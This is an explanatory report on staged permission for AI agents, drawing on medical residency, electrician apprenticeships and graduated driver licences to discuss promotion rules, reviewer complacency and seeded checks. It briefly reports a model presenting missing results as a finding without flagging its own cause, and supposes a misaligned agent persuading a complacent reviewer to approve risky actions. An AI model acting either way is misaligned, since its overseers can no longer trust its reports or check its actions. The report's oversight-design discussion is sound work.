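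Permission can also become outdated as skills decline. Directors of surgical training report that residents' skills decline markedly during research breaks, which usually last one to three years. Ten Cate and Taylor therefore recommend an expiry period for each activity, since some skills need practice every week or month and others survive a gap of years. A doctor whose permission has lapsed could give up the activity or work under supervision until colleagues trust them again. The training programme can set the period but cannot enforce it after the doctor has left.

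### Can hospitals gather enough evidence?

In 2014, the Association of American Medical Colleges published 13 activities that every new resident should be able to do on their first day with a supervisor nearby. They include taking a history, writing prescriptions and recognising an emergency. The association then asked 503 directors of residency programmes how many of that year's new residents had been ready for each activity in their first week, and the directors' confidence varied widely. From 2014 to 2021, ten medical schools studied whether they could judge their own students' readiness.

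The schools trained groups of teachers to review each student's record and make mock decisions, which had no effect on graduation. In 2019, four schools made 2,415 such reviews, each covering one student and one activity, for 349 students:

- 41% ended with a decision that the student was ready.
- 23% ended with a decision that the student was progressing but not ready.
- 7% turned up evidence that the student was not progressing.
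- 28% ended without a decision, usually because there was too little evidence.

Even when the groups judged a student ready, they had moderate or high confidence in only 71% of cases. Results improved in 2020, when teachers had recorded more observations and judged about 60% ready. The gaps were largest in work that students rarely do, such as starting emergency care or obtaining a patient's consent. Amiel and colleagues report that when the pilot ended, none of the ten schools was ready to let these decisions affect promotion or graduation.

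These students had spent years in medical school, much of it in hospitals, and their schools had volunteered and prepared for the task. The schools still lacked evidence on more than a quarter of the questions. Time at work produces evidence only if the trainee does the relevant task and someone watches and records the result.

Taiwan went further in 2025, when all 35 of its ear, nose and throat programmes had to submit their committees' actual decisions to a shared platform. Chen, Yu and colleagues analysed 3,504 decisions about 292 residents and found that 73% met the national target for the resident's year. Final-year residents accounted for 42% of the missed targets. Their target for nearly all activities is level 5, but the typical decision was level 4, and at least a quarter were level 3 or lower.

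Residents whose committees reported once a year had less than half the odds of meeting a target that other residents had, after adjustment for factors such as region and year of training. The researchers see this as a sign that the assessment system holds some residents back. That is plausible, but better-run programmes may both review residents more often and train them better. The frequency of reviews also made no clear difference in the final year, when the gap was largest. And since experts set the targets by consensus, without testing them against results, a missed target might mean that the resident was slow, the committee was cautious or the target was too ambitious. The study had no patient data that could settle this.

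### Do good ratings mean better care?

The largest studies of patients use a related measure called milestones, which describe a resident's expected progress in areas such as knowledge, patient care and professionalism. American programmes have rated residents on milestones since 2013 and report the ratings twice a year. The ratings come from much the same sort of workplace observation as entrustment decisions, but they don't authorize a resident to do anything, so these studies test entrustment only indirectly.

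Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, compared milestone ratings with scores on the internal medicine certification exam. They followed 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors through 455,120 hospital stays of patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. Doctors with high overall milestone ratings had no better results than doctors with low ones. The death rate within seven days was 2.7% higher in relative terms for patients of the highly rated doctors, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

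Exam scores did predict results. Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than patients whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter, and 9.3% less likely to be readmitted in that time. Since 3.5% of patients died within seven days, the difference in mortality comes to about three deaths per 1,000 stays. The researchers adjusted for patients' characteristics and differences between hospitals, but high-scoring doctors may still differ from others in ways the data don't capture. Even the supervisors' ratings of medical knowledge, the quality closest to what the exam tests, predicted none of the outcomes.

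So years of observation at work appear to have missed something that a written exam picked up. The ratings do seem to capture how doctors treat people, though the differences found in two studies are small. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* (Chen, Mylod and colleagues, 2025) covered 1,349 doctors in their first year after training. About 83% of patients gave the best overall rating to doctors with higher communication ratings, compared with 80% for the rest. *Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice* (Han and colleagues, 2023) covered 9,340 doctors and found that those with the lowest ratings for professionalism and communication were about 1.2 times as likely to draw the most complaints.

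The evidence on surgeons is mixed. Chen, Mylod and colleagues cite one study that found no link between milestone ratings and deaths or complications after operations, and another that found a link for one type of aortic operation. A third found links after using machine learning to search many patterns in the ratings, but searching many patterns makes a chance finding more likely.

All these studies are limited because they include only doctors who finished training. If committees had used the ratings to hold back every dangerous resident, the remaining doctors might differ little from one another, and the ratings would look useless even though they had worked. The studies therefore cannot show how much harm the whole process prevents, but they do suggest that a hospital would be unwise to drop the exam.

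A more direct approach is to change the amount of supervision and see what happens to patients. Finn, Metlay and colleagues (2018) did this in *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety*, a nine-month randomised trial at a large teaching hospital. Each of 22 attending physicians, the senior doctors in charge, spent one period joining the residents' daily rounds of patients already admitted and another available but not on the rounds, in random order.

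There were 91.1 medical errors per 1,000 patient-days when the attending physician joined the rounds, compared with 107.6 otherwise. That is 15% fewer, but with 1,259 patients the difference could easily be due to chance. The effect on trainees was clearer. Interns, who are first-year residents, spoke for 55 minutes per round instead of 64, and the share of more senior residents who felt autonomous fell from 97% to 58%. Attendings rated the quality of care higher when they had joined the rounds, although error rates were not clearly lower.

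The trial was too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit from closer supervision. It also compared two fairly safe arrangements, since residents could reach a senior doctor in both. It therefore provides some evidence that moving from level 2 to level 3 need not do much harm, but it does not show that residents can work safely without a senior doctor to call.

*Association between independent practice time and patient outcomes in the emergency department*, a study of three emergency departments in Taiwan, suggests a possible limit on independent work. Patients did no worse when a resident worked independently for 30 to 120 minutes than when the period was under 30 minutes, but more patients came back within three days when it exceeded 120 minutes. The study was observational, and a long wait for the senior doctor may partly reflect a harder case or a busier shift.

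### Why supervisors pass trainees they doubt

The main weakness of supervised practice is that supervisors dislike failing people they work with. A supervisor may like the resident, dread an appeal, or feel that a few bad days are not enough evidence. Ten Cate and Taylor note that promotion then becomes the default for a struggling trainee, because nobody has gathered enough evidence to refuse it. They add that these supervisors tend to think about the trainee's career and not about future patients.

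It is hard to say how often this happens, because the records don't show whether a pass was deserved. The pilot shows how much the default can matter. Its groups judged students ready in 41% of reviews and could not decide in another 28%. If every undecided case had ended in promotion, about 70% would have passed on the same evidence.

Ratings also seem to become more generous as graduation approaches. Chen, Mylod and colleagues used ratings from six months before graduation, because the final ones vary less and are prone to leniency. They suggest that some directors may mistake the recommended level for a requirement, which would give them a strong reason to award it to everyone. Gray and colleagues used end-of-residency ratings, so leniency may partly explain why they found no link between ratings and patients' outcomes. Leniency is probably not the whole explanation, because the surgical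 study that found no link used earlier ratings.

One remedy is to have supervisors consider the patient's welfare when they decide. Ten Cate and Taylor added a section on risks to their standard description of an activity for this reason, citing research in which thinking about patients' welfare helped supervisors make difficult decisions. For cataract surgery, the risks listed include a detached retina and infection inside the eye. Committees may also help, because the doctor who works with the resident every day no longer has to refuse alone.

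Supervision levels probably also make it easier for committees to be honest. A committee can keep a resident at level 3 for one activity without failing them, and the resident can keep working and try again in six months. Taiwan's committees placed residents below target in 27% of decisions, so they were evidently willing to withhold independence this way. It is less clear how many undeserved promotions any of these remedies prevents.

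A shop manager is unlikely to feel sorry for a refund agent, but could still adopt the same default of promoting it unless somebody gives a reason not to, because the manager wants the clerk's time back. The manager can guard against this by writing down beforehand what evidence a promotion needs and refusing the promotion if any of that evidence is missing.

### What carries over to AI agents

Proposals for an AI "residency" already exist, and Utah has tried staged permission for an AI system that renews prescriptions. Granting permission task by task is probably the easiest part of residency to copy. "Handling refunds", for example, includes different jobs. Refunding a parcel that the courier admits losing takes little judgement, but deciding whether a customer tore a coat or received it torn takes a good deal. The manager could let the agent settle lost parcels alone while the clerk still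 checks every damage claim, and record the results for each task separately.

Using several observers also makes sense. The clerk sees whether a decision follows the policy, warehouse staff see what came back in the box, and a fraud specialist may recognise a pattern across many claims. Another copy of the same model would add less, since it may have the same blind spots. Even good reports from all these people should not replace a test with known answers, because supervisors' ratings predicted little about patients' survival in the study by Gray and colleagues.

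The agent's ability to ask for help needs its own test, because the agent's equivalent of level 3 depends on it. Suppose the manager prepares 1,000 claims, 50 of which cannot be settled properly without more information. The agent refers 40 of those 50 to the clerk, along with 60 of the other 950. The clerk reads 100 claims instead of 1,000, but the agent has decided ten that it should have referred. The manager has to judge whether those ten mistakes and 60 needless referrals are acceptable.

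This test should use real decisions as well as an interview. When a resident gives a sensible account of when they would call for help, the supervisor can judge it against long experience of how such people behave. A language model can answer the same question very well and still fail to ask for help when it needs it. In Epoch AI's pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra presented missing answers as a finding and did not flag that its own setting had caused them.

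Some of the medical method works only because the trainee is a person with a general education. Utrecht can rely on two observations and two conversations partly because the student has passed years of other exams and shares much of the examiner's common sense. A student who treats two patients well will almost certainly notice if a third stops breathing, even if no one has tested this. With an AI agent, good results on ordinary claims are weaker evidence of how it will handle unusual ones, so the manager needs many more cases and must deliberately include unusual ones.

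Residents also learn from being supervised, so the same months improve the doctor and produce the evidence for promotion. An AI agent does not necessarily learn from the clerk's corrections. Unless someone adds them to its instructions or training, it may make the same mistake in week ten as in week one. If someone does add them, the earlier results come from a configuration the shop no longer uses.

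## Limits on early work: apprentices and learner drivers

A hospital supervisor who doubts a resident has to say so, which many supervisors are reluctant to do. Fixed limits avoid this problem because they apply whatever the supervisor thinks. In many American states, a 16-year-old with a new licence may not drive alone late at night, and a police officer can enforce that rule without judging anyone's driving. But a fixed limit restricts a skilled beginner as much as a poor one.

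### How Washington State limits a trainee electrician

Under Washington State law (*RCW 19.28.161*), anyone learning electrical work must have a training certificate and work under a certified electrician. Each electrician may supervise one trainee on a site for general electrical work, or two in specialties such as house wiring or signs. The electrician must be on the site for at least 75% of each working day, so a trainee may work alone for up to two hours of an eight-hour day. During the last six months of the required experience, an apprentice may work with no electrician on site.

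Washington State's *RCW 19.28.191* requires 8,000 hours of experience, about four years of full-time work, before a trainee can take the exam for general electricians. At least 4,000 of those hours must be on new industrial or commercial installations, so a trainee who has wired only houses does not qualify. Since July 2026, the state's Department of Labor & Industries has also required new candidates to meet the education and work requirements of a registered apprenticeship.

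The exam has 60 questions on the national electrical code and electrical theory, and 17 on state law. Candidates take it on a computer, may consult their books, and need 70% to pass. The *Electrical Certification Candidate Information Bulletin* (2025) from PSI, the company that runs the exam, warns that on-the-job experience is typically not enough to pass. The exam has no practical part, so the state relies on the supervised hours as evidence that a candidate can wire a building.

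Washington law limits how far general trainees may work alone and leaves the choice of jobs largely to the electrician in charge, but it is more specific about some narrow specialties. One maintenance specialty covers lighting circuits up to 277 volts and 20 amperes and other circuits up to 250 volts and 60 amperes, but excludes repairing or replacing circuit breakers. A trainee in this specialty can take the exam after at least 90 days of constant supervision. One who passes may work alone while completing the rest of the 2,000 or more hours needed for the certificate. A general apprentice waits about three and a half years for the same freedom, so Washington lets trainees work alone much sooner where the scope is narrow.

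### Time served or skill shown

The U.S. Department of Labor's *Registered Apprenticeship Training Approaches* (2026) sets out three ways an apprenticeship programme can measure progress. The sponsor, usually an employer or a joint body of employers and a union, chooses one when it registers the programme.

A time-based programme requires at least 2,000 hours on the job and follows a written schedule of the kinds of work to cover. This ensures that apprentices spend time on the work, but slow learners finish at the same time as quick ones. A competency-based programme requires apprentices to demonstrate each listed skill, through written and hands-on tests where appropriate. It can hold back someone who has worked many hours without learning much, but it may miss problems that nobody listed or that appear only after months of work. A hybrid programme requires both the skills and a minimum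 number of hours. Quick learners can finish early once they reach the minimum, but apprentices may still spend those hours repeating the same tasks.

In March 2026, the department dropped its rule that competency-based apprentices spend at least twelve months on the job. It also removed a cap that limited credit for earlier experience to half of the training. It made both changes because the underlying regulation contains neither limit. There is a good case for dropping the minimum, since making people wait after they have shown every skill defeats the purpose of measuring skill. But the sponsor verifies the skills, and a sponsor short of qualified workers has a reason to pass apprentices early. The twelve-month minimum was a crude protection against that. The department now recommends that officials carefully review the records of anyone who finishes after less than six months with a sponsor.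 It encourages a final assessment but does not require one.

### What an hour of experience means for software

Even for people, hours are a rough measure. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries counts time spent in safety meetings, cleaning up and, for service work, driving between jobs, as long as these are a normal part of the trade, so an hour of sweeping counts as much as an hour of wiring. Hours probably work tolerably well because someone who spends four years on building sites will meet many kinds of fault and remember some of them.

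Three hundred copies of the refund agent working at the same time would log 8,000 hours in less than 27 hours. Those hours can be evidence of how the agent handles refunds, but only if the cases vary, since 8,000 hours of claims for lost parcels would show almost nothing about how it handles claims for torn coats. They do not measure learning, because the agent may learn nothing from its work.

Calendar time still has some value, because a busy day in March includes no Christmas returns and may not include the kinds of fraud that appear the next month. The manager could require a minimum number of cases of each important kind, spread over several months, instead of counting hours. Washington's requirement of 4,000 industrial or commercial hours has a similar purpose.

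The limit on trainees per electrician is easier to adapt. A clerk who needs three minutes to check a claim can check 160 in an eight-hour day. If the agent decides 1,000 claims a day, the clerk cannot be supervising most of them, even if the system records an approval for every one. Washington does not count hours that a trainee worked when there were too many trainees per electrician. The manager could likewise exclude approvals from days when the clerk had more than 160 claims to check, which would keep many careless approvals out of the agent's record.

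Washington also gives less weight to experience that it can't easily check. An electrician from another state without a certificate earned by examination needs 16,000 hours of experience, twice the usual number, to take Washington's exam. A manager could likewise treat reports that an agent did well elsewhere as useful but weaker evidence.

### The stages of a driving licence

The US government records every fatal road crash together with the driver's age, so researchers can measure the effects of staged driving licences unusually well. Under graduated driver licensing, a new driver goes through three stages:

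1. **Learner.** The beginner drives only with a supervising adult, in most programmes for at least six months.
2. **Intermediate.** The beginner may drive alone, but not late at night, or not with more than a set number of young passengers, or both.
3. **Full licence.** The special limits end.

The second stage of licensing restricts night driving and teenage passengers because both are especially risky for young drivers. Between 1996 and 2007, 43 states adopted staged licensing programmes. A British proposal for "L-plates" on medical AI, named after the sign learner drivers display, has since applied the idea to AI, as have staged permits for driverless cars.

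*Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* (Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling, 2011), a review for the medical evidence group Cochrane, covers 34 studies from four countries. In the first year of a programme, crashes among 16-year-olds fell by a median of 15.5%, and crashes causing injury fell by a median of 21%. Each figure comes from only five studies, and the falls in injury crashes ranged from 2% to 46%. The reviewers could not tell which parts of the programmes had the most effect.

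Most of this research focused on the youngest drivers. Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011), in *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers*, followed all four ages across the United States from 1986 to 2007. They compared periods when states had both night and passenger limits with periods when states had none of the main elements of graduated licensing. They adjusted for other factors that affect crashes, and measured fatal crashes per head of population:

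| Driver's age | Change in fatal crash rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 26% lower | 35% lower to 16% lower |
| 17 | 9% lower | 17% lower to 1% higher |
| 18 | 12% higher | 1% higher to 23% higher |
| 19 | 5% higher | 2% lower to 13% higher |
| 16–19 combined | 3% lower | 8% lower to 3% higher |

MDedge's *Graduated Driver Licensing Cuts Younger Teens' Fatal Crashes* gives the published totals as 1,348 fewer fatal crashes at 16 and 1,086 more at 18. Masten's 2011 doctoral dissertation, *National Study of Teen Driver Licensing Systems*, includes an earlier draft of the article with totals for ages 16 to 19. There, the programmes were associated with 1,780 fewer drivers in fatal crashes at 16 and 17, and 1,343 more at 18 and 19. The draft concludes that 75% of the reduction among younger teenagers was "merely delayed rather than prevented". That percentage is rough because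 the estimates for 17 and 19 could be due to chance, but the net benefit is clearly much smaller than the result at 16 suggests.

One likely reason for the rise at 18 is that some teenagers wait until the rules no longer apply. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2014) reports that New Jersey was then the only state whose staged system covered new drivers aged 18 or over. Elsewhere, an 18-year-old could often get a licence within weeks, according to KBIA, a Missouri radio station. After California introduced its staged system, fewer people there got licences at 16 and 17, and more got them at 18 and 19. Researchers could not check whether this happened nationally because national licence counts were unreliable.

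Another possible reason is that teenagers who did go through the stages had driven less by the time they turned 18. If teenagers are avoiding the rules, a state can extend them to older beginners. Australia typically applies its staged rules to all new drivers under 25 (Senserrick, Boufous and colleagues, 2018, *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions*). But if the limits leave drivers short of practice, applying them to more people could make that problem worse.

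### Safer drivers or less dangerous driving?

Staged licensing can prevent crashes by making drivers better, or by keeping beginners out of dangerous situations while the limits last. Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway (2010) tried to separate these effects in *Behavioral impact of graduated driver licensing on teenage driving risk and exposure*, and concluded that graduated licensing reduced accidents by limiting how much teenagers drove and did not make them better drivers.

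Masten's results for passenger limits fit that conclusion. When states allowed no more than one teenage passenger for at least six months, fatal crash rates were 20% lower for 16-year-old drivers and 12% lower for 17-year-olds, with no clear difference at 18 and 19. One would expect this pattern if the limit kept friends out of the car for a while but taught the driver little.

Longer learner periods showed a similar pattern. In states that required nine to twelve months, the rate was 26% lower for 16-year-olds and 17% lower for 17-year-olds, with no clear change at older ages. Greater skill is only one of four possible causes Masten suggests. The others are that people start driving alone later, fewer people get licences, and learners seldom crash with an adult beside them.

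Among 18-year-olds, the fatal crash rate was 20% higher in states that required 50 to 60 hours of supervised driving than in states that required none. Masten checked whether overlap with other licensing rules or a general rise in crashes among adults could explain the difference, and neither seemed to. The extra practice may not be the cause, since a law can require 50 hours without ensuring that families complete them, and a long requirement may persuade some teenagers to wait until 18 to get a license. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that requiring more hours produces better drivers.

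People learn from driving. Curry, Foss and Williams report that drivers who get their first intermediate licence between 18 and 20 crash often at first, but that their crash rates fall rapidly over the first year. According to the RAC Foundation, novices need a lot of independent driving to become safe, but this driving is dangerous while they are novices.

Newer evidence is more favourable to staging. In *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022) studied 136,643 people aged 16 to 24. Applicants under 18, who had to complete driver training and follow the staged rules, did better on the licence exam than older applicants, who were exempt. They also crashed less in their first year with a licence than people who got theirs at 18, the group with the highest crash rate. The training and the learner stage could explain this,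 but many of the younger drivers were probably still under night and passenger limits for some of that year, and teenagers who get a licence early may differ from those who wait. A UK government summary concludes more confidently that staged licensing reduces crashes among novices of all ages, though a fall in crashes does not show that drivers have become more skilled.

The manager of the refund agent could easily confuse the two effects. Suppose the agent receives 1,000 claims a month, 800 for lost parcels and 200 for damaged goods. It gets 2% of the parcel claims wrong and 20% of the damage claims. At first, the manager lets it decide only parcel claims and gives the damage claims to the clerk.

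| Situation | Parcel errors | Damage errors | Agent's total errors | Agent's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 16 | 40 | 56 | 5.6% |
| Parcel claims only | 16 | None | 16 | 2.0% |
| Limits lifted, agent unchanged | 16 | 40 | 56 | 5.6% |
| Limits lifted, agent better at damage claims | 16 | 20 | 36 | 3.6% |

While the limit lasts, both the number of errors and the error rate fall by more than half, even though the agent has not improved at anything. If the manager lifts the limit because of the 2% rate, all 40 damage errors come back. The manager can detect real improvement only by comparing the agent's results on damage claims before and after the limit.

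The limit is still worth having because it prevents 40 errors by the agent each month and gives the shop time to fix the agent or find a better one. It provides no evidence about the work it excludes, though. A teenager cannot practise driving at night without being on the road at night, but the agent can draft a decision on every damage claim while the clerk makes the real one without seeing the draft. Comparing the drafts with the clerk's decisions would show how often they disagree, and a specialist could investigate the disagreements and a sample of the cases where they agree.

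The manager should also be wary of limits that end on a fixed date. Ending a driver's limits at 18 makes some sense because people usually mature between 16 and 18, even if they drive very little. But an agent that has handled only parcel claims for six months may be no better at damage claims than on its first day.

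## Permission tiers for AI agents and the rules for moving between them

A manager needs a better reason than a fixed date to lift an agent's limits, and also has to decide which permissions the agent would get next. Several researchers have proposed tiers for AI agents, but few have worked out what evidence should be required to move an agent from one tier to the next.

### Five levels named after the user's role

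Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the part the user still plays. To show that a developer can choose the level, they describe the same research assistant, with the same model and tools, working at each one. For the refund agent, with the clerk as its user, the levels would look roughly like this:

| Level | User's role | What happens to a claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The clerk handles it and asks the agent for help, such as a summary of past orders |
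| 2 | Collaborator | The clerk and the agent share the work, and the clerk can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent handles it and asks for the clerk's advice along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The agent handles it and turns to the clerk only when it is stuck or needs a consequential step approved |
| 5 | Observer | The agent handles it alone, and the clerk can only read the log or switch the agent off |

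Feng and colleagues suspect that the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They find it easier to justify when the agent works in a closed environment, or when users would make the results worse by intervening.

A shop would need finer steps than these. An agent that asks before every payment and one that asks only above $200 both seem to fit level 4, because the user can choose in advance which actions need approval. But the first agent could send the clerk hundreds more claims to approve each day.

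Level 4 can also carry risks similar to those of level 5. Some AI companies' safety rules treat an agent as riskier if it can complete certain tasks, such as earning money, on its own. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs only one simple approval to do the same carries similar risks. The approval makes the agent safer only if the user might refuse to give it.

An autonomy certificate would set the highest level at which a particular agent may work. To apply, the developer submits a working agent for private testing and an "autonomy case", an evidence-backed argument that the agent will act at the stated level and no higher. The issuer is an outside body, which could be a government institute, a nonprofit such as METR or a company. It runs its own tests and either issues the certificate or asks for a revised agent or a better case. The certificate covers one configuration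 in one environment, so the developer has to renew it when either changes.

Unlike a dog's certificate, an autonomy certificate sets no minimum standard of work. An incompetent refund agent could still qualify for a level 3 certificate, as long as it reliably consulted the clerk.

Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level by first testing it without help. If it completes the tasks to the required standard, it is at level 5, the highest. Otherwise a user starts giving approvals, then advice, then more active help until the agent succeeds, and the amount of help determines the level. This partly conflicts with their view that autonomy is separate from capability, since a weaker agent needs help more often and so gets a lower level. The test also reveals little about whether a capable agent will stop and ask when it should, which a business needs to know before it lets staff stop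 reading the agent's work.

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes a similar four-stage ladder, from agents that only recommend to agents that work quite independently within set policies. It illustrates the stages with an agent that answers customers' emails, an example the paper makes clear is not an empirical test. It proposes that agents should move up based on demonstrated reliability, but gives no figure for how much is enough.

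### A formula for promotion

In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) try to supply the missing rule for moving between tiers. Their agent has a separate tier for each skill, much as a medical resident can have different supervision levels for different procedures.

In the first tier, the agent watches people work and produces nothing. In the sandbox tier, it writes isolated drafts, and a supervisor reviews all of them. In the draft tier, it produces work meant for real use, but a person approves each piece before it has any outside effect. In the autonomous tier, it acts alone under continuous monitoring, and a person steps in only for exceptions.

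Moving from watching to the sandbox takes only a person's permission. For later promotions, the system divides the agent's outputs on that skill into windows, which are consecutive batches of equal size. The correction rate is the share of outputs in a window that a person had to correct. The agent moves up only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The correction rate in the latest window is lower than it was three windows earlier.
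2. The latest correction rate is at or below a fixed threshold.
3. If the organisation has a validated automatic quality scorer, a set share of the latest outputs reaches a minimum score.
4. A person authorizes the promotion, and the system records it.

With *ρₜ* for the correction rate in window *t* and *τ* for the threshold, the first two conditions are *ρₜ* < *ρₜ₋₃* and *ρₜ* ≤ *τ*. Weber and Taneja do not fix the window size or the threshold, so suppose the shop chooses 50 claims and 5%:

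| Window | Corrections in 50 outputs | Correction rate | Lower than three windows earlier? | At or below 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 24% | No earlier window | No |
| 2 | 9 | 18% | No earlier window | No |
| 3 | 6 | 12% | No earlier window | No |
| 4 | 2 | 4% | Yes (24%) | Yes |

The agent first qualifies after the fourth window. If its quality scores are also high enough, the manager can approve or reject the promotion.

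Because the rule demands improvement, an agent that needed exactly one correction in every window would never qualify. Its rate of 2% would be comfortably under the threshold, but it would never fall. The condition makes sense for an apprentice who is expected to learn on the job. For an agent that is already competent when it starts, the manager could reasonably accept four good windows in a row instead.

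With only fifty outputs in a window, luck also matters. Even if the clerk catches every error, an agent that is wrong 10% of the time will have two or fewer corrections in about 11% of windows. The system can check again after each window, and the chance of at least one such result in ten windows is about 69%. If the manager required two such windows in a row, the chance for any given pair would be about 1%.

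The system can move a skill back to a lower tier without anyone's permission. It does so when the correction rate rises above a demotion threshold, or when it is too uncertain because the work looks unfamiliar. To regain the higher tier, the agent must meet the promotion conditions again and get a new authorization. This asymmetry makes sense for refunds because an unnecessary demotion wastes some of the clerk's time, while a premature promotion can lose money.

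The demotion threshold should be well above the promotion threshold. Suppose an agent's true correction rate is a steady 4% and the shop demotes it above 5%. About a third of windows will contain three or more corrections by chance, so the agent will keep moving between tiers. With a demotion threshold of 10%, chance would trigger a demotion in only about 1% of windows. If the agent's rate jumped to 20%, the shop would still demote it after a single window about 95% of the time.

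Those figures depend on somebody still checking. In the autonomous tier, people look only at exceptions, so the correction rate could stay low even if many refunds were wrong. Weber and Taneja keep automatic quality scores running, which provides another warning sign, but the shop would also need a person to check a random sample. At 1,000 claims a day, checking one in twenty would fill a window of 50 every day.

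Weber and Taneja ran a small pilot in which one language model answered 40 to 60 prompts in each part, and another scored the answers from 0 to 1 on six qualities, such as whether they gave a clear next step. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system received structured material on an expert's methods. It fell to 0.930 when the topics shifted and returned to 0.957 after a change of technique. The scores came before any human review, and no agent moved between tiers, so the pilot did not test the promotion rule or show whether agents that meet its conditions go on to work well alone.

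### When reviewers stop catching errors

The rule counts corrections, and nobody corrects an error they haven't noticed. The number the system records is really a product:

**Correction rate** = agent's error rate × share of errors the reviewer catches

Suppose the agent gets 10% of claims wrong, which is five in a window of 50, and the clerk catches two of the five. The system records two corrections, a rate of 4%. On that condition, the agent looks as good as one that is wrong only 4% of the time and has a reviewer who catches every error.

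Requiring improvement doesn't solve this. An agent might make 12 errors in every window. If the clerk gets bored and catches all 12 in the first window, then nine, then six, then two, the record will match the table exactly and the agent will meet both correction-rate conditions.

Weber and Taneja recognise the problem and connect it with automation complacency, people's tendency to check an automated system less carefully once they trust it. They cite a 2010 review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey that found complacency in experts as well as beginners. A clerk who has just read 300 correct drafts has reasonably learned that reading the next one carefully will probably change nothing. Attention is therefore likely to fall as the agent improves, around the time the manager is deciding whether to promote it.

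The same thing can happen without any formal promotion. *Toward Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) gives the example of credit-scoring tools that banks classed as support for human decisions. Reviewers deferred to the tools more and more, until the tools were in effect making the decisions.

Users of coding agents also let them act without step-by-step approval more often as they gain experience. In Anthropic's 2026 data on Claude Code, from before the company made automatic checks the default, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions. By around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newcomers.

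Many of these users seem to have switched from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong, so they were probably still paying attention. That may be a good way to supervise a programming agent, since a programmer can often see a mistake and undo it. It would work less well for refunds, because a false claim looks much like a valid one even after the agent has paid it.

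Feng and colleagues raise the worse possibility that a misaligned agent (one whose objectives conflict with its user's) could exploit a disengaged user and gradually persuade them to approve risky actions. The correction rate might then fall because the agent had become better at persuading the clerk.

The third condition gives some protection because an automatic quality scorer doesn't get bored. But the scorer in the pilot was a language model, which may miss the same errors as the agent. Validating the scorer also requires careful human judgments, so the shop still needs attentive people.

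Weber and Taneja recommend "periodic seeded checks", in which someone plants errors to see whether the reviewer catches them. They don't give a procedure, but a simple one would work for the shop. Over a few weeks, a colleague slips 20 wrong drafts into the clerk's queue, and the software blocks those payments whatever the clerk decides. If the clerk catches eight, the catch rate is 40%. Dividing the recorded correction rate of 4% by 0.4 gives an estimated error rate of 10%.

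Twenty planted errors are too few for a precise estimate. The clerk's real catch rate could plausibly be from 19% to 64%, which would put the agent's error rate between about 6% and 21%. That range doesn't allow for chance in the 4% itself. But even the low end is above the shop's threshold, so the manager has good reason not to promote the agent yet.

The planted errors must resemble the agent's real mistakes. If the colleague plants refunds for orders that don't exist, the clerk may catch all of them and still miss a subtly altered receipt. The checks should also run all year, because a clerk who knows which week the errors are planted will read more carefully that week. Telling the clerk that the queue always contains some planted errors seems fair and may help keep them attentive.

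### Licences for medical AI

Under the Digital Apprentice rule, one organisation can choose the thresholds, review the work and authorize the promotion, even though it also wants the savings that promotion would bring. Licensing proposals for medical AI would give outsiders some of those powers.

In November 2025, Eric Bressman, Carmel Shachar, Ariel Stern and Ateev Mehrotra proposed in a medical journal that the United States license medical AI much as it licenses doctors and nurse practitioners. Penn LDI, the health economics institute where Bressman is a fellow, says current federal rules work best for a narrow tool from a single manufacturer, such as software that identifies high-risk lung lesions. A newer product may combine one company's model with another's fine-tuning (extra training for a particular use) and outside plug-ins, and the rules do not make clear who is accountable for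 the result.

The proposal closely follows a doctor's path into practice. An AI system would first have to pass "national board examinations" on defined skills, then complete a supervised "residency" in accredited health systems. The licence would specify which functions the system may perform, for which patients and how independently, with guidance on how a clinician should supervise each function. Every year, the system would take an updated set of tests, and a board would review its clinical results.

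A committee at each hospital would also decide which of the licensed functions to allow, monitor local results, and withdraw a permission if those results fell below a set level. The hospital could allow less than the licence permits, but not more. Local review matters because a system that works well in one hospital may do worse with another's patients.

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a more specific version in April 2026, aimed at AI that acts without a clinician supervising each step. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman describes how it might work in a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. The AI would have to at least match the median score of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam and on any relevant specialty exams. It would next see a set number of patients while human clinicians reviewed its cases. It might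 then get a one- or two-year licence to take histories and recommend next steps in that clinic, but not to prescribe without a clinician.

The exam would probably exclude few leading models, because they already do very well on this kind of question. Most of the useful evidence would therefore have to come from the supervised period. Bergman says the AI must show "adequate performance on a set patient volume" in that period, but does not specify the standard or the number of patients. The reviewing clinicians could also become complacent, just as the clerk could.

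Both teams want new federal bodies to run their schemes. Bergman's team would have Congress create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight. Developers' fees would fund the office, and its certificates would bind the states. Neither scheme is law, though at least one bill in Congress would license AI to prescribe drugs.

Britain has moved closer to adopting a staged scheme for medical AI. Its medicines regulator, the MHRA, set up a national commission on the subject, which reported in September 2026. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the commission wants new AI models to start under close supervision and tight restrictions, like learner drivers with L-plates, and to get fuller authorization after showing that they are safe and effective in real use. Monitoring would continue for as long as the product is in use.

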